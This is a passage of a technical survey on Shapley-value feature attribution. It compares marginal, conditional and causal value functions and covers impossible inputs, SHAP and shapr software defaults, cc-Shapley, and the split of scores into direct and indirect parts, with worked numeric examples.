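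A score far from zero also does not establish that the feature affects the real outcome. Cheng and colleagues mention the link between ice cream sales and drownings. Raising the sales figure in the data can raise a model's prediction of drownings, but selling ice cream does not cause drownings. They prove that their average effect is non-zero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome under strong conditions: the data include every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model has learned the conditional probabilities precisely, and the independences in the data match the causal graph. In simulations that met these conditions, the features with non-zero effects matched the direct causes almost perfectly. When they left out direct causes that had no recorded parent or stand-in among the features, the match fell to between 69% and 86%.

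### Impossible inputs

In the AND example X2 always copies X1, so the row (1, 0) never occurs. The marginal scores nevertheless depend on the model's output for that row. Consider three models: one outputs x1 AND x2, one outputs x1, and one outputs x2. They agree on both rows that do occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no test on real data could tell them apart. With (0, 0) as the background, their marginal scores for the case (1, 1) are quite different:

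| Model | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | ½ | ½ |
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |

Critics object to the marginal rule's use of such rows. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. To score a licence holder, the marginal rule fixes the licence at "yes" and draws ages from the whole population, which produces 12-year-olds with licences. The training data contains no one like that, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that the resulting attributions can mislead when features are highly correlated.

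*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves the objection formally for data that lie on the diagonal line x1 = x2 inside a square. Someone can get the SHAP explanation they want by changing the function only at points off the line. Therefore, someone who already knows the prediction for a case learns nothing more from its SHAP explanation about how the function behaves on real data.

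Rozenfeld replies that the difficulty comes from sparse data and from models that extrapolate poorly. On this view, the definition is sound and the problem is a practical one that people can at least partly fix. The derivation above supports this view. A trained model returns some output for every row, possible or not, so all the controlled direct effects exist and the score averages them correctly. Impossible rows can even be useful to a programmer. If editing the licence field changes the output, the code uses that field, whether or not the edited row could occur.

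This justifies the definition, but a user still cannot tell from a score how much of it comes from impossible rows. High accuracy on real data is no evidence that the model behaves sensibly on those rows.

Some rows have no right answer to extrapolate towards. Suppose Alice's bank checks only men's credit and records the result as "none" for women. To score Alice, the marginal rule fixes the result at "none" and draws the gender from all applicants, so some of the resulting rows describe men whose credit nobody checked. The bank's policy contains no decision for such men, and more data would not help because the policy rules these cases out.

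One remedy is to average only over realistic rows. *RelShap* (2026) trains a separate classifier to recognize them and discards the rest, so the explanation depends on the quality of the classifier. The method also loses the link to controlled direct effects, because the two expectations in the derivation no longer draw the other features from the same distribution. For example, if the licence is fixed at "yes" and the classifier rejects every row with a child, the remaining ages are higher than in the whole population. For a model that uses only age, fixing the licence then changes the expected prediction, so the licence gets credit although the model ignores it.

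The joint-marginal variant removes more of the correlations between features, which makes the problem of impossible inputs worse. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest. People may find an explanation easy to follow even when it relies on many inputs that could not exist.

### Defaults and warnings in the SHAP software

Whether SHAP computes marginal values depends on its settings. For tree-based models, the default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47, according to SHAP's documentation. With this setting, SHAP computes marginal values if the user supplies background data, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reported the same behavior for users who supplied a reference dataset.

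Without background data, "auto" switches to "tree_path_dependent", which weights the branches of each tree by the number of training rows that went down them. The resulting scores are not generally marginal Shapley values. Suppose a tree first splits on season and then makes the same temperature split, with the same predictions, in both branches, so that its output depends only on temperature. When season is fixed at winter, the calculation uses only the winter branch, whose counts come from winter days, so the expected prediction falls. Season therefore gets credit, though it would score zero with background data.

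For linear models, the "masker", the component that fills in the unfixed features, determines whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional. The Independent and Partition maskers give marginal values, and the Impute masker gives conditional ones.

SHAP's "interventional" option for tree models does not account for how the features cause one another. A reader could easily conclude that it does, because the documentation says the option handles dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues.

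*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues on SHAP's website, warns against causal readings of SHAP values. It uses simulated customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, so the true effects are known. The trained model predicts more renewals for customers who report more bugs, although reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Customers who need the product are more likely to renew, and they also use it more, so they find and report more bugs. Advertising has no effect on renewal either, but it gets positive scores because it is correlated with features that affect renewal.

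SHAP makes the opposite error with sales calls, understating their total effect. In the formula that generates the data, one more call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 by adding to the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product, which is not available to the model. Dillon and colleagues explain that SHAP attributed most of that effect to the interactions feature. Their code supplies no background data, so under the current default these are path-dependent scores, but marginal values would also omit the effect through interactions. When they retrained the model with sales calls as its only feature, the SHAP values came closer to the true total effect.

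## Conditional Shapley values and the mixing of influence with correlation

The problem of impossible inputs goes away if the unfixed features come only from cases that match the fixed ones. This is the conditional rule from the first section:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In the driving licence example, fixing the licence at "yes" now draws ages only from licence holders, so no 12-year-old drivers appear. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that features in real data are very rarely independent and that treating them as if they were can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They also give a statistical reason for the conditional rule, which is that the conditional expectation is the guess of the model's prediction with the smallest average squared error when only the features in S are known.

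The rule is hard to apply because it needs a different conditional distribution for each set S, and these distributions are unknown. Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate them. The simplest assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian, which gives the conditional distribution by formula. Another gives more weight to training rows whose values for the fixed features are closer to those of the case being explained. It works well for up to about three fixed features and worse beyond that. In a simulation with a linear model and three Gaussian features, all their estimates were more accurate than assuming independence once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured accuracy against the exact conditional Shapley value, so the simulation does not show whether conditional values are the right thing to estimate.

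### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues think they are not, and their main example needs only two features. Each is 0 or 1, the model outputs the first one, f(x1, x2) = x1, and in the data X2 always equals X1. Both values are equally common. The conditional rule gives

v(∅) = ½
v({1}) = x1
v({2}) = x1
v({1,2}) = x1

The third line is the important one. Someone who learns X2 also learns X1, and therefore knows the prediction. The score of X2 is

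φ2 = ½ (x1 − ½) + ½ (x1 − x1) = x1/2 − ¼

X2's conditional Shapley value is ¼ when both features are 1 and −¼ when both are 0. X1 gets the same score, although the model uses X1 and ignores X2. A non-zero conditional score therefore does not show that the model uses the feature. The null player property still holds, because X2 changes the value function v. The marginal rule instead gives X2 zero and X1 the whole difference from the baseline.

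Any model that agrees with this one on real data gets the same conditional scores, because the conditional rule never runs a model on a row that cannot occur. The previous section compared the models x1, x2, and x1 AND x2, which differ only on such rows but have quite different marginal scores. In all three models, each feature has a conditional score of ¼ for the case (1, 1).

### The formula for two correlated features

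For a linear model f = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2, Rozenfeld gives the conditional scores in closed form. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ:

φ1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2)
φ2 = β2·x2 + (ρ/2)(β1·x2 − β2·x1)

The first term in each line is the marginal score. The second term moves credit between the features, and its sign is opposite in the two lines, so the total stays the same.

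In the two-feature example, β1 = 1, β2 = 2, ρ = 0.8, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.3. The scores are

φ1 = 1 + 0.4 × (2 − 1.3) = 1.28
φ2 = 2.6 + 0.4 × (1.3 − 2) = 2.32

X1 has a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 1.6 and a total effect of 2.6, but its score of 1.28 matches none of them. The score differs from the direct effect because of the two transfers in the second term. X1 gains 0.8, half its indirect effect, and loses 0.52 to X2 because warm days tend to fall in summery parts of the year. On days with x2 = 1.3, X1 averages 1.04 and adds that much to the expected prediction, and X2 gets half of it.

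The 0.8 reflects an effect of X1, but the 0.52 reflects only correlation, because heating the air does not change the season. The score for X1 is its direct effect plus half its indirect effect minus an amount due to correlation, and nobody can recover these three parts from the score alone.

Rozenfeld's main objection is that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still receive a nonzero score. If the model did not use X1, so that β1 = 0, X1 would still score (ρ/2)·β2·x1 = 0.8. Someone who wants explanations to include indirect effects might welcome this, since X1 affects the prediction through X2. But if the model used only X1, X2 would score 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52, even though it has no direct or indirect effect on that model's prediction.

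### Three causal structures with the same scores

The conditional scores depend only on the model and the distribution of the data, so causal structures that produce the same distribution also produce the same scores. In the two-feature example X1 causes X2, but the distribution would be the same if X2 caused X1, with X1 = 0.8·X2 plus noise. It would also be the same if a hidden variable Z with variance 1 caused both, with each feature equal to √0.8·Z plus its own noise of variance 0.2.

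The direct effects are 1 and 2.6 in all three structures, because the model is the same. The total effects of moving X1 from 0 to 1 and X2 from 0 to 1.3 differ:

| Causal structure | Total effect of X1 | Total effect of X2 | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.28 and 2.32 |
| X2 causes X1 | 1 | 3.64 | 1.28 and 2.32 |
| Z causes both | 1 | 2.6 | 1.28 and 2.32 |

In the last row neither feature has any indirect effect, and the whole transfer of 0.28 comes from a correlation that Z creates.

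Rozenfeld explains the result by considering the two orders in which the features can be fixed. If we fix X1 first, X1 gets 2.6 and X2 gets the remaining 1. If we fix X2 first, X2 gets 3.64 and X1 gets −0.04. Each feature's conditional score is the average of its two values. On Rozenfeld's reading, the conditional rule treats correlation as causation, because it behaves as if each feature caused the other, whether or not either does. Rozenfeld concludes that nobody should use the rule with correlated features.

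That conclusion follows if the scores are supposed to measure effects. Supporters of the conditional rule mostly want them to measure information, meaning how much someone learns about the prediction from knowing a feature's value. Causes and effects are informative about each other, so a measure of information should not depend on which is the cause.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues named the two positions "true to the model" and "true to the data". The argument for being true to the model rests on examples like the one from Janzing and colleagues. Someone who wants a different prediction may see that X2 scored ¼ and try changing it, but the prediction will stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that marginal scores were the better guide to changing a model's prediction.

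Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the strongest experimental case for conditional Shapley values. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. It had learned to get the same information from other features. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

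Someone could therefore use marginal scores to hide a model's bias. But the experiment also shows a limit of conditional scores, because an auditor could not tell from them that one network used the sex field and the other had almost stopped using it.

In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues tested explanations of an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the first five features followed the opposite value from the rest. The detector identified these outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give its five largest scores to those five features. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when noise was lowest and in two thirds when it was highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The marginal rule mixes values from different rows,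 and many of the mixed rows are outliers, so the detector flagged them for reasons unrelated to the case being explained.

This benchmark favors the conditional rule, much as the benchmark in Janzing and colleagues' experiments favored the marginal one. Its "correct" answer describes how the case departs from the data. The marginal scores instead described how the detector responds to changed inputs, which few people who ask why a case is an outlier would want to know.

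Frye and colleagues also tested what conditional scores measure. They predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, fitting a separate model to each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched its conditional score in the model that used all ten. They also prove that in the limit of a perfect model, v(S) becomes the probability of the outcome given the features in S. The scores then describe statistical relationships in the world and no longer depend on the particular model.

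This is useful in science, where the model is often only a way to study the data. Chen and colleagues looked for genes with a real influence in biological data, using a Lasso model, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep one feature from a correlated group. Conditional scores recovered more of the true features than marginal scores because they spread credit to the correlated features that the model had dropped. But marginal scores also did well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, so the spreading can happen in the model instead of the explanation.

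Researchers still disagree about whether the conditional or the marginal rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as standard, while other work from the same year calls the marginal rule dominant. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) ties the choice to the question, and recommends conditional values for finding out which features carry information about the prediction, as opposed to the effect of intervening on them. There is no choice when nobody can run the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) addresses this case by estimating attributions from data and recorded predictions, so it cannot test how the model responds to changed inputs.

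### Why the choice is a catch-22

Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22", because avoiding the faults of one means accepting those of the other.

The marginal rule relies on the model's output for unrealistic rows. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial rows that SHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

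The conditional rule requires a model of how all the features relate to one another, which can be harder to build than the model being explained. Errors in this feature model carry over into the scores. The *Semiparametric Inference* paper notes that two current software packages for conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, do not supply confidence intervals with established coverage, and it develops such intervals for scores averaged over a population. Tree-based shortcuts do not solve the problem. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, roughly followed the marginal scores in the LSD data instead of the conditional ones.

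Even with perfect estimates, conditional scores depend on which features an analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the two-feature example, suppose the data record the temperature twice, once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit, and the model's predictions stay the same. With three features, X1 comes before both temperatures in a third of all orders and after at least one of them in the other two thirds. Its score becomes

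φ1 = ⅓ × 2.6 + ⅔ × (−0.04) = 0.84

X1's score has fallen from 1.28 to 0.84, which is less than its direct effect. Each temperature scores 1.38, so together they total 2.76 instead of 2.32. The added column contains no new information, and the model's behavior on real data has not changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that if one of two identical columns is a sensitive attribute, two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers. Under the marginal rule, a copy that the model ignores scores zero and does not change the other scores.

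For such audits, conditional scores do have the advantage that they can give credit to a feature that acts only through a proxy, as race does in redlining.

### Correlations that conditioning creates

So far the correlations were already present in the data. Conditioning can also create an association between two variables that are independent. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simulation 15% of patients have diabetes, and the size of the breakfast has nothing to do with who has it. Both raise the glucose reading:

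glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. Glucose is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, which the literature calls a collider. Suppose the reading is 133. If the patient ate little, diabetes is the likely explanation. If the patient ate a lot, breakfast explains much of the reading. By Martin and Haufe's formula, the probability of diabetes falls from roughly 80% for a carbohydrate intake of 50 to roughly 15% for an intake of 70.

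A large breakfast therefore gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected people from diabetes. Martin and Haufe compute their scores for the outcome Y instead of a trained model's prediction, using v(S) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]. For a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, this equals the conditional value function.

A good model subtracts the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so raising the breakfast entry lowers its prediction. The negative score correctly describes this behavior, though it is false as a statement about diabetes. The marginal rule would also give breakfast a negative score in this case.

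Their correction, called cc-Shapley for "causal context", treats the feature being scored differently from the features around it. The scored feature keeps its observed value, while an intervention sets the others. The contribution of feature j to a set S becomes

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level removes the arrows into glucose, so the level no longer says anything about diabetes or breakfast. The score of breakfast is then exactly zero. Glucose still gets credit, and knowledge of the breakfast still helps to interpret the reading, but that help now counts towards glucose. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero whenever the causal graph contains no open path between it and the outcome, that is, no route that could make the two statistically dependent.

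Intervening on the scored feature as well would not be useful here, because every feature would score zero. Diabetes causes high glucose and not the reverse, so setting the glucose level would not change who has diabetes.

The experiments support the correction, mostly on simulated data:

- Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how the importance of X1 changed when they took X2 into account. Where X2 was mainly a collider, observing X2 usually changed the importance of X1 a lot, while setting X2 left it almost unchanged.
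- In a simulated diabetes dataset, a body mass index of 35 instead of 25 raises the probability of diabetes from about 12% to 27%. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless gave high values of the index a negative score, because blood sugar measurements are common effects of the index and diabetes. The cc-Shapley scores were positive.
- In a dataset on eight proteins in cells, ordinary scores for high levels of the protein PKC were mixed or negative, although PKC on its own had a slight positive association with the target protein. The cc-Shapley scores kept the positive sign.

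The protein result is the weakest of the three. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so the comparison is with each protein's importance on its own, a measure that Martin and Haufe themselves consider insufficient.

The cc-Shapley method needs a causal graph without hidden common causes and two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. Its scores also lose the efficiency property, so they no longer have to add up to the difference from the baseline. It still only observes the scored feature, so the feature's score includes any association that comes from a common cause. The method therefore removes one kind of non-causal credit but does not isolate direct or indirect effects.

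### What a score of zero establishes

People often use scores to rule features out. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine when a score of zero justifies this. The null player property guarantees that a feature that never changes v scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may still change v, because its contributions can cancel, as they can in marginal scores. Raskutti et al. prove the one-way guarantee for causal Shapley values and note that nobody has established how often cancellation happens in practice.

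The two-feature example shows that it can happen with conditional values. Take a day with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9, so that the prediction is 2. If we fix X1 first, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 0.52. If we fix X2 first, it rises to 2.52, and fixing X1 then lowers it by 0.52. The conditional score of X1 is

½ × 0.52 + ½ × (−0.52) = 0

On this day X1 still has a direct effect of 0.2 and a total effect of 0.52. What a score does establish depends on the value function:

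| Value function | A feature must score zero if | A non-zero score shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the model ignores it | the model uses it |
| Conditional | learning its value never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known | it carries information about the prediction |
| Causal | setting its value never changes the expected prediction, whatever else has been set | it affects the prediction, directly or through other features |

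Raskutti and colleagues also consider Shapley values that divide a model's accuracy among its features. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3 → outcome, X1 adds no accuracy once the model has X3. But X1 does help a model that lacks both X2 and X3, so its Shapley value is not zero. In simulations with two such chains, SAGE, which uses Shapley values of this kind, was worse than every other method they tried at identifying the earlier features as unnecessary. Those features do cause the outcome, though, so giving them credit is a mistake only if the goal is to find which features the model can do without.

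A variant called MinShap uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. It correctly assigned zero to the earlier features in the chains. It also assigned zero to every feature in simulations where features affected the outcome only in combination, because each feature contributes nothing when it is added alone.

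## Causal Shapley values and their split into direct and indirect parts

In the two-feature example, the conditional rule moves 0.8 from X2 to X1 because X1 affects X2, and 0.52 from X1 to X2 because the two are correlated. The causal rule from the first section keeps the transfer of 0.8 and drops the 0.52, because it fixes features by intervention in the world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Heskes and colleagues proposed this value function so that the scores would reflect each feature's total effect on the prediction. In the two-feature example, X2 averages 0.8 if someone sets X1 to 1, while X1 still averages 0 if someone sets X2 to 1.3. The two missing values are therefore

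v({1}) = 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6
v({2}) = 0 + 2 × 1.3 = 2.6

and the scores are

φ1 = ½ × 2.6 + ½ × (3.6 − 2.6) = 1.8
φ2 = 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8

The two scores are equal only by coincidence. For a linear model β1·x1 + β2·x2 whose features average 0, where a one-unit change in X1 changes X2 by α on average, the general formulas are

φ1 = β1·x1 + ½·α·β2·x1
φ2 = β2·x2 − ½·α·β2·x1

X1 gets its direct effect and half of its indirect effect, and X2's attribution falls by that half. All four Shapley properties still hold, and a null player is now a feature that never changes the expected prediction, either directly or through other features.

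### Splitting each contribution in two

A score of 1.8 does not show how much of X1's credit is direct. Heskes and colleagues therefore split each contribution before averaging. Suppose someone has already set the features in S and now sets feature i, and let R be the features that remain unfixed. The split uses three expected predictions:

- Start: E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]
- Halfway: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]
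- End: E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i)]

At the halfway point, feature i has its actual value, but the features in R keep the distribution they had before i was set. At the end, their distribution reflects the effect of setting i. The direct part is the change from start to halfway, and the indirect part is the change from halfway to end. The two parts sum to the whole contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Averaging each part over all orders divides the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

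With two features there are two orders and four steps:

| Order | Step | Start | Halfway | End | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 before X2 | set X1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| X1 before X2 | set X2 to 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 before X1 | set X2 to 1.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| X2 before X1 | set X1 to 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, setting X1 to 1 while X2 still averages 0 raises the expected prediction to 1. The average of X2 then rises to 0.8, which adds another 1.6. In the bottom row, X2 is already fixed at 1.3, so X1 has no indirect part in that order. Averaging the two orders gives X1 a score of 1.8, with a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of 0.8, which is half the true indirect effect.

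X2's score of 1.8 is entirely direct, but it is smaller than X2's true direct effect of 2.6. If X2 comes first, it moves from an average of 0 to 1.3, which has an effect of 2.6. If X1 comes first, X2's average has already risen to 0.8, so X2 moves only another 0.5, which has an effect of 1. The direct part is the average of these two effects.

The same split works for conditional values if we replace setting with observing. For marginal values, the indirect part is always zero, as explained earlier. Applied to the two-feature example, the three rules give:

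| | X1, direct | X1, indirect | X2, direct | X2, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.48 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.52 |
| Causal | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| True effects | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |

The conditional rule gives X2 an "indirect" part of 0.52, although X2 affects only the prediction. It also gives X1 a direct part that is less than half its true direct effect. The causal rule avoids both errors. It is the only one of the three rules that gives an indirect part to X1 and none to X2, but two of its four numbers still differ from the true effects.

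### What the parts measure

Heskes and colleagues call the two parts the "direct effect" and the "indirect effect", but in mediation analysis these terms refer to different quantities. The difference between the two usages is easiest to see with one feature, one mediator and no hidden common cause.

If the feature comes before its mediator, the direct part equals the natural direct effect, averaged over reference values from the data. The indirect part equals the version of the natural indirect effect that includes the interaction, f(x, M(x)) − f(x, M(x*)), averaged in the same way. If the mediator comes first, the direct part is a controlled direct effect with the mediator at its actual value, and the indirect part is zero. The averages over both orders are therefore

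direct part = ½ · natural direct effect + ½ · controlled direct effect
indirect part = ½ · indirect effect including the interaction

In a linear model, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal, so X1's direct part of 1 is correct in the two-feature example. The two effects differ in the AND example, where X2 copies X1 and the model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The case to explain is (1, 1), and the reference value is 0, so the prediction starts at f(0, 0) = 0.

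If X1 comes first, setting it to 1 while X2 stays at 0 does not change the output. X2 then takes the value of X1 and the output rises to 1, so the whole contribution is indirect. If X2 comes first, setting it to 1 does not change the output because X1 is still 0. Setting X1 to 1 then raises the output to 1, so the whole contribution is direct. Averaging over the two orders gives X1 a direct part of ½ and an indirect part of ½, although its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero.

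With the average prediction as the baseline, as Heskes and colleagues use, the two parts are ¼ each. Half of all cases have an output of 1, so the average is ½ and only ½ remains to divide.

X1's total score with reference value 0 is 1, which equals its total effect. X2 scores 0 even though the model uses it, because X2 is always 1 once X1 is 1. A model that outputs x1 would have the same total scores, 1 and 0, but X1's score would be entirely direct. The split can therefore distinguish two models that have the same causal Shapley values.

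To do so, it relies on the model's output at the halfway point, the row (1, 0), which pairs the new value of X1 with the old value of its mediator X2. This row never occurs in the data. The causal value function has a milder form of the same problem. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0 produces the row (0, 1), which the model never saw in training, although someone could create it by intervening on X2. Causal Shapley values thus avoid some of the marginal rule's impossible inputs, but not all.

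When a feature has several mediators, its indirect part combines the effects through all those not yet fixed when the feature is added. Suppose season affects rentals through temperature and through humidity. The indirect part for season covers both routes if season comes before both mediators in the order, but only the route through humidity if temperature is already fixed. Averaging over orders combines these cases into one number.

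A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised this problem. The reviewer found the split interesting but unsystematic, because it was not obvious how to divide a total influence among a larger number of paths. Heskes and colleagues replied that the averaged indirect effect already includes all possible paths, in the "game-specific way" inherent to Shapley values. The total does include them all, but it does not show how much of season's effect runs through temperature.

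The causal rule also doesn't help with Alice, whom the bank rejected without checking her credit score. If gender has no effect on credit, fixing one doesn't change the distribution of the other. The causal and marginal values are then the same, and her gender and credit still share the responsibility equally. Urbaniak and colleagues regard causal Shapley values as an improvement on SHAP but criticize them for ignoring which causal routes were active in the particular case. Their own method holds some variables at their actual values while it changes others, so the credit check still doesn't happen. But it needs a trained model of how the whole system generates its data, while causal Shapley values need only data and a causal graph.

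### Chains, forks, common causes and cycles

Heskes and colleagues compare the rules on four causal structures that produce the same data, using a linear model that ignores X1 and reads only X2:

- **Chain:** X1 causes X2. X1 could be the season, X2 the temperature and the prediction a number of bicycle rentals.
- **Fork:** X2 causes X1. X2 could be the season, X1 the temperature and the prediction a hotel's occupancy, which in this case depends on the season alone.
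- **Confounder:** a hidden variable causes both. X1 could be obesity, X2 sleep apnea and the prediction hours of sleep, with a genetic predisposition behind both conditions.
- **Cycle:** X1 and X2 cause each other, as when obesity worsens sleep apnea and sleep apnea worsens obesity.

X1 can have no direct part here, because the model ignores it. X2 can have no indirect part, because its only possible route to the prediction other than the direct one runs through X1. Every combination of rule and structure therefore produces one of only three patterns. With f = 2·x2 and the data of the two-feature example, the patterns are:

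| Pattern | X1 (all indirect) | X2 (all direct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | 2.6 |
| Evenly split | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Root cause | 1.6 | 1 |

The amount at stake is 1.6, which is the indirect effect of X1 if X1 causes X2. X2 can keep all of it, share it equally with X1 or lose all of it to X1. Which pattern appears depends on the rule and the structure:

| | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
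|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | direct only | direct only | direct only | direct only |
| Conditional | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split |
| Causal | evenly split | direct only | direct only | evenly split |
| Asymmetric conditional | root cause | direct only | evenly split | evenly split |
| Asymmetric causal | root cause | direct only | direct only | evenly split |

The asymmetric variants average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects.

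The marginal and conditional rows are each constant, so neither rule distinguishes between the causal structures. The causal rule gives X1 credit in the chain and the cycle, where changing X1 would change X2, and gives it none in the fork and the confounder, where it would not. The asymmetric conditional rule assigns credit correctly in the chain and the fork, but it also gives X1 credit in the confounder. Restricting the order doesn't prevent this because neither feature causes the other, so both orders are still allowed.

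The result of this comparison follows from algebra, but the comparison assumes that the analyst knows which of the four structures is true.

### Sampling with a partly known graph

To calculate v(S), software has to draw the unfixed features as they would be after the intervention. With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, each unfixed feature depends only on its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents:

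P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = product over unfixed features j of P(X_j | parents of j)

Parents in S take their fixed values, and the other parents take the values the software has just drawn. Features in S have no factor of their own because the intervention replaces whatever normally determines them.

Few people can draw a complete causal graph of their features, so Heskes and colleagues ask only for a partial order, a list of groups in which earlier groups may cause later ones. Within a group, the analyst doesn't have to specify which feature causes which, only whether the features depend on each other because of a hidden common cause (the confounder) or mutual influence (the cycle).

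Each group then supplies one factor, and the factors are multiplied together. For a group G, let G_rest be its unfixed features and G_S its fixed ones:

- Common cause: P(X_G_rest | parents of G)
- Mutual influence: P(X_G_rest | parents of G, x_G_S)

The formulas differ only in the last term. If two features are correlated because of a common cause, setting one does not affect the other, so the formula omits the fixed members of the group. If the features influence each other, the others respond to the fixed ones, so the formula treats the fixed values as if they had been observed.

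The proof uses Pearl's rules for when an intervention has no effect and when it has the same effect as an observation. Intervening on a later group has no effect on earlier ones. Intervening on a parent group has the same effect as observing it, as long as no hidden cause links one group to another. Within a group, which rule applies depends on whether the features share a common cause or influence each other.

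Olsen works through the sampling for bicycle data in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to the R package shapr. The first group contains only the number of days since January 2011. The next contains two seasonal variables, the cosine and the sine of the time of year, and the analyst attributes their dependence to a common cause. The last contains temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity, which influence each other. Suppose only the cosine is fixed. The software then

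1. draws a day number from its ordinary distribution,
2. draws a sine that fits this day number, ignoring the fixed cosine, and
3. draws the four weather variables together, given the day number, the sine and the fixed cosine.

If the analyst had chosen mutual influence for the seasonal variables, step 2 would also take the cosine into account. To get v(S), the analyst repeats the steps many times, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs.

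The pseudocode in Heskes and colleagues' supplement differs from their formula in one detail. For a group of features with a common cause, the pseudocode draws the unfixed features independently of one another, while the formula draws them jointly, which preserves the correlation from their common cause. This difference appears only when at least two features in the group are unfixed.

This method gives marginal Shapley values if all features belong to one group with a common cause, because then no feature affects any other, and conditional Shapley values if they all belong to one group with mutual influence. Using either kind of value can therefore be read as making a causal assumption about the features, although most users don't make it knowingly.

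### Causal values in shapr

Heskes and colleagues released their method as an R package called CauSHAPley, which assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian. They built it on shapr, a package for conditional Shapley values that now includes the method itself. According to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), the method works in shapr with every estimation approach that samples the unfixed features, but not with those that fit a regression to predict v(S) directly from the fixed features. Such a regression is fitted to observed data, so it estimates v(S) for features observed at the fixed values, not set to them.

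A user supplies the groups in the "causal_ordering" argument and states in the "confounding" argument whether the features in each group have a common cause. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2026) explain in the package's manual, *Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values*, that shapr computes conditional values if "confounding" is left empty. Entering a causal order without "confounding" therefore has no effect on the scores unless the user also requests an asymmetric variant. The main function has no argument for reporting the direct and indirect parts separately.

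Causal values take longer to compute because every step after the first runs once for each value drawn in the step before. In Olsen's example, with seven features and 144 days to explain, Gaussian sampling took 30 seconds for causal values, 11 for conditional values and 10 for marginal values. Part of the difference arose because the causal run went through all 128 sets of features while the others stopped early. The repeated steps add more time with slower estimation methods, and Jullum and colleagues advise using the faster ones where run time is a concern.

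shapr also reports an error measure for v(S), the average squared difference between v(S) and the actual prediction. In Olsen's Gaussian runs this was about 1.09 million for conditional values, 1.15 million for causal values and 1.40 million for marginal values. These figures cannot show which rule is right. Conditional expectations minimize squared error, so exact causal values would still do worse on this measure whenever they differ from conditional ones. The measure is useful for comparing two estimates of the same v, but it does not test the causal order.

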